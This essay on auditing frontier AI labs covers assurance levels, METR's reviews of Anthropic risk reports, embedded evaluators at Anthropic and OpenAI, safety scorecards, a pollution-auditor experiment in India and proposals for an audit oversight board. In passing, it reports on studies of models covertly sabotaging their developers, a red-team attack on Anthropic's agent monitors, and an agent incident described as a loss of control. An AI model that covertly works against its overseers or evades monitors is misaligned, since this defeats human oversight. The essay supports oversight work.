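Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AAL-2 audit. OpenAI spent more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past runs, so two days of that review cost about as much as the paper's lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Confidentiality and a shortage of qualified auditors are harder problems.

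An audit can go out of date within days. One proposal is for each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would re-examine governance once or twice a year, review large training runs and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change constantly.

### What each level could reveal about decision failures

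Brundage and colleagues do not rate the levels by how well they expose decision failures, but their descriptions suggest what auditors might find.

| Level | Underestimating a risk | Resisting information about it | Leaving nobody accountable for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A dangerous ability that the lab's tests missed | A contradiction between two documents, but not a warning that both leave out | A policy that names no decision-maker |
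| AAL-2 | Favourable test results that the lab selected from a mixed set | A warning that disappears between a test log and a summary, if it is in the sample | A gap between the official approvers and the people who actually decided |
| AAL-3 | A weak estimate, before the lab acts on it | A warning that has stalled in staff messages | An objection that the person in charge ignored |
| AAL-4 | Hidden models or test results | Altered or missing records | An approval that someone wrote after the event |

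AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors can study decisions in any depth. Suppose auditors had been examining OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when one of its internal services crashed on 5 July and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At AAL-1, they would have been testing one system and might never have heard of the crash. At AAL-2, they could have asked for recent incident tickets and found the one from 27 June that described the agents' message board. At AAL-3, they could have read that ticket as soon as staff wrote it and had about ten days to raise the alarm before the tests resumed.

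The highest levels mainly add protection against deception, but most documented failures at labs seem to have been honest mistakes. According to the paper, even at AAL-3 the best available methods for aligning a model may have unknown weaknesses. Auditors who share a lab's mistaken confidence in those methods could read every message and still approve its decision. A second group of auditors with different assumptions might help more than stronger proof that nobody lied.

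External audits would allow a lab to correct faults before the auditors publish. Customers benefit from the corrections, but a final report that omits the corrected faults could hide how poor the lab's original decisions were. Auditors can avoid this by listing what the lab changed and when.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2025, among the first audits at AAL-1. Anthropic's report covered sabotage, the risk that its models might secretly work against the company's intentions. Anthropic thought the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed. METR reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

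In May 2026, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which reviews another Anthropic argument, that models automating research and development posed little risk of catastrophe. The review lists some of the confidential evidence METR used: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR. METR tries to say when a conclusion depends on confidential evidence.

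METR published both the original version of this review and an update that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix explains the differences. Publishing both lets readers see what METR thought of the report before the changes, including the faults it found.

METR has also begun to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing from the public that was important to the report's conclusions.

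In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of test can expose an underestimated risk directly, because it shows whether the lab detects the attack.

The written reviews are best at checking whether a lab's evidence supports its estimate of a risk. They are less useful for finding out who overruled whom, because a lab can answer dozens of questions about its models without describing an argument between two executives. They also depend on staff telling the truth and on the lab choosing a capable reviewer. Both are easier to assume while the risk is low. A lab would have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient reviewer if the review might force it to cancel its most valuable model.

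### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can follow a model's development and talk to the people responsible for it.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the company's three tiers of evaluators. Organisations on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is on the top tier.

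Anthropic gave the six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Its employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic designs its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

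Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, but METR can only report what it finds.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside a model). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

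The table compares the published terms of three of the teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
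| Limits on publication | Removals in a few predefined categories | Removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Removal of confidential information, and no results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and workspace. It can also take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The committee will receive the full findings, including evidence about internal-only models that the public cannot see.

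Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo describe the limits of its work publicly. One important limit for auditing decisions is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester said that a manager had dismissed her warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact, but asking for a second witness would do that without giving the company the final say.

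Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

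OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise".

Judging by the published terms, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better suited to finding decision failures than OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors, because it covers Anthropic's safety practices and staff can talk fairly freely. OpenAI's assessors mostly study models, tests and monitors. They may notice a decision failure while doing so, but nobody has asked them to look for one.

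Even a well-informed evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings no weight in their decisions. An outsider could later check, for each recommendation, whether it led the lab to change a training run, a release or a rule.

### Scorecards from public information

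A scorecard's publishers need no access to a company, so they can grade labs that refuse to admit auditors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, one of the best-known scorecards. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability.

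The institute collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the eight completed. A panel of eight experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, while most of the others received grades in the D range.

A lab's average grade can hide a serious weakness in one area. If a lab earned a B (3 points) in five areas and an F (0 points) in governance, its average would be 2.5, between a C and a B. The governance grade and the evidence behind it are therefore more useful than the overall result to readers who care about decision failures.

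Companies also control most of the evidence. The panel may mark down a lab that has a good procedure for stopping a release but has not published it. The panel also cannot check whether a lab's managers follow the procedures it does publish. Scorecards can show that a lab has promised too little and give it a reason to publish more, but they cannot show how it made a particular decision.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the companies they audited

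Most auditors depend on the company they audit for access, money or future work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test whether changing this arrangement would make audits more honest. They report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

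Since 1996, Gujarat had required some of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. To discourage dishonesty, the state made auditors renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and could revoke their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more business.

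Some auditors sold reports for as little as $200–300, less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely used them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions. The researchers kept the old system for about half of them, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
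- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated some readings at factories that had kept the old system, to see how honest auditors were under it. In 29% of the audits there, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

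Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders.

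The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped further in the second year. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. For example, if auditors weren't randomly assigned, a lenient one could win business even if someone occasionally checked the readings.

### Whether the result would carry over to AI labs

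Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, whereas there are perhaps a dozen leading AI labs and only a handful of organisations that can audit them. This makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. In some professions, auditors start to worry about their independence when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. To stay below 15%, an auditor that worked only for labs would need at least seven equally large clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also do other kinds of work.

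Random assignment of auditors is also harder. If only one organisation knows how to test a particular risk, there is nobody else to assign. A lab might also have a genuine security reason to reject an auditor. It could explain the reason to an independent body, which would choose another auditor at random if it agreed. This would prevent labs from using security as an excuse to avoid a strict auditor.

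Unannounced checks would have to be much more frequent for audits of AI labs. With a 20% chance of a check each time, an auditor who took 30 sets of readings would have a 99.9% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8³⁰), but one who examined three labs a year would have only a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). With so few audits, a second team could check part of every one.

A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a pollution reading. A verdict on whether a release decision was reasonable is harder to check, because competent people may disagree. But the team could reread the same messages and interview some of the same staff to see whether the first auditors left out anything important.

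Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest change to copy. If five labs each contributed $1 million a year, the fund would cover one AAL-2 audit of each lab at the paper's lowest estimate, and no auditor's fee would depend on a favourable finding. Some auditors might still hope to work for a lab later, so they would also need a waiting period before taking a job there.

The more honest reporting would probably carry over to AI labs better than the fall in pollution. The factories faced a regulator that could close them, and a lab's managers may not change their decisions if an unfavourable audit has no consequences. The false readings in Gujarat also suggest that auditors could now look for test results that keep falling just below the level that would require a lab to strengthen its safeguards. If they find this pattern, someone should repeat the tests.

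### A board to oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit board to assign the auditors, hold the money and arrange the checks. It would be like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The PCAOB now sets auditing standards, inspects some audits and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. Companies still choose their own auditors.

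An AI audit board could set out what evidence each assurance level requires and withdraw accreditation from auditors who claim more than they have checked. The government would approve the board's standards. The board could also settle disputes about access, so that a lab could not delay an awkward audit indefinitely. Such a board would be especially valuable for auditing decision failures, because there are few established standards for judging how a lab made a decision.

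The PCAOB's record suggests that inspections can expose poor audits but don't eliminate them. In 2023, its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits examined. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, poor work was common two decades after the board was created.

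Inspectors can also become too close to the firms they inspect. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI audit board would face the same risk, because its inspectors, the auditors and the labs would all recruit from the same small group of experts.

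A board could make audits worse by setting detailed rules too early. Auditors might then complete the required tests but miss a new risk that those tests don't cover. Brundage and colleagues want standard procedures for planning and reporting an audit, but would let auditors choose their methods and widen their inquiry.

### How far the rules reach

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to promising audits of how a lab controls its risks. Its signatories agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments support that commitment. In principle, an audit of a lab's controls should include the decisions people make when a control fails. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

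California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding, but it regulates a lab's decisions mainly through the documents it requires. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and ensure that staff follow their safety framework. The law does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Officials can therefore penalise a lab more easily for a false statement about its procedures than for a poor decision that followed them.

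Two California bills from 2025 addressed the market for audits. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The standards each body chose would largely have determined whether certification covered a lab's decisions. AB 1405 would have required certain AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but would not itself have required an audit of a lab's decisions.

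The European Union's rules go further in testing models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice expects companies to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code covers decision-making mainly through its rules on responsibility for risk and the company's yearly review of its own framework, neither of which requires an outside audit.

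Courts can examine decisions more closely, but usually after harm has occurred. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case continues, the state's lawyers could demand internal messages and question executives under oath, which OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot do.
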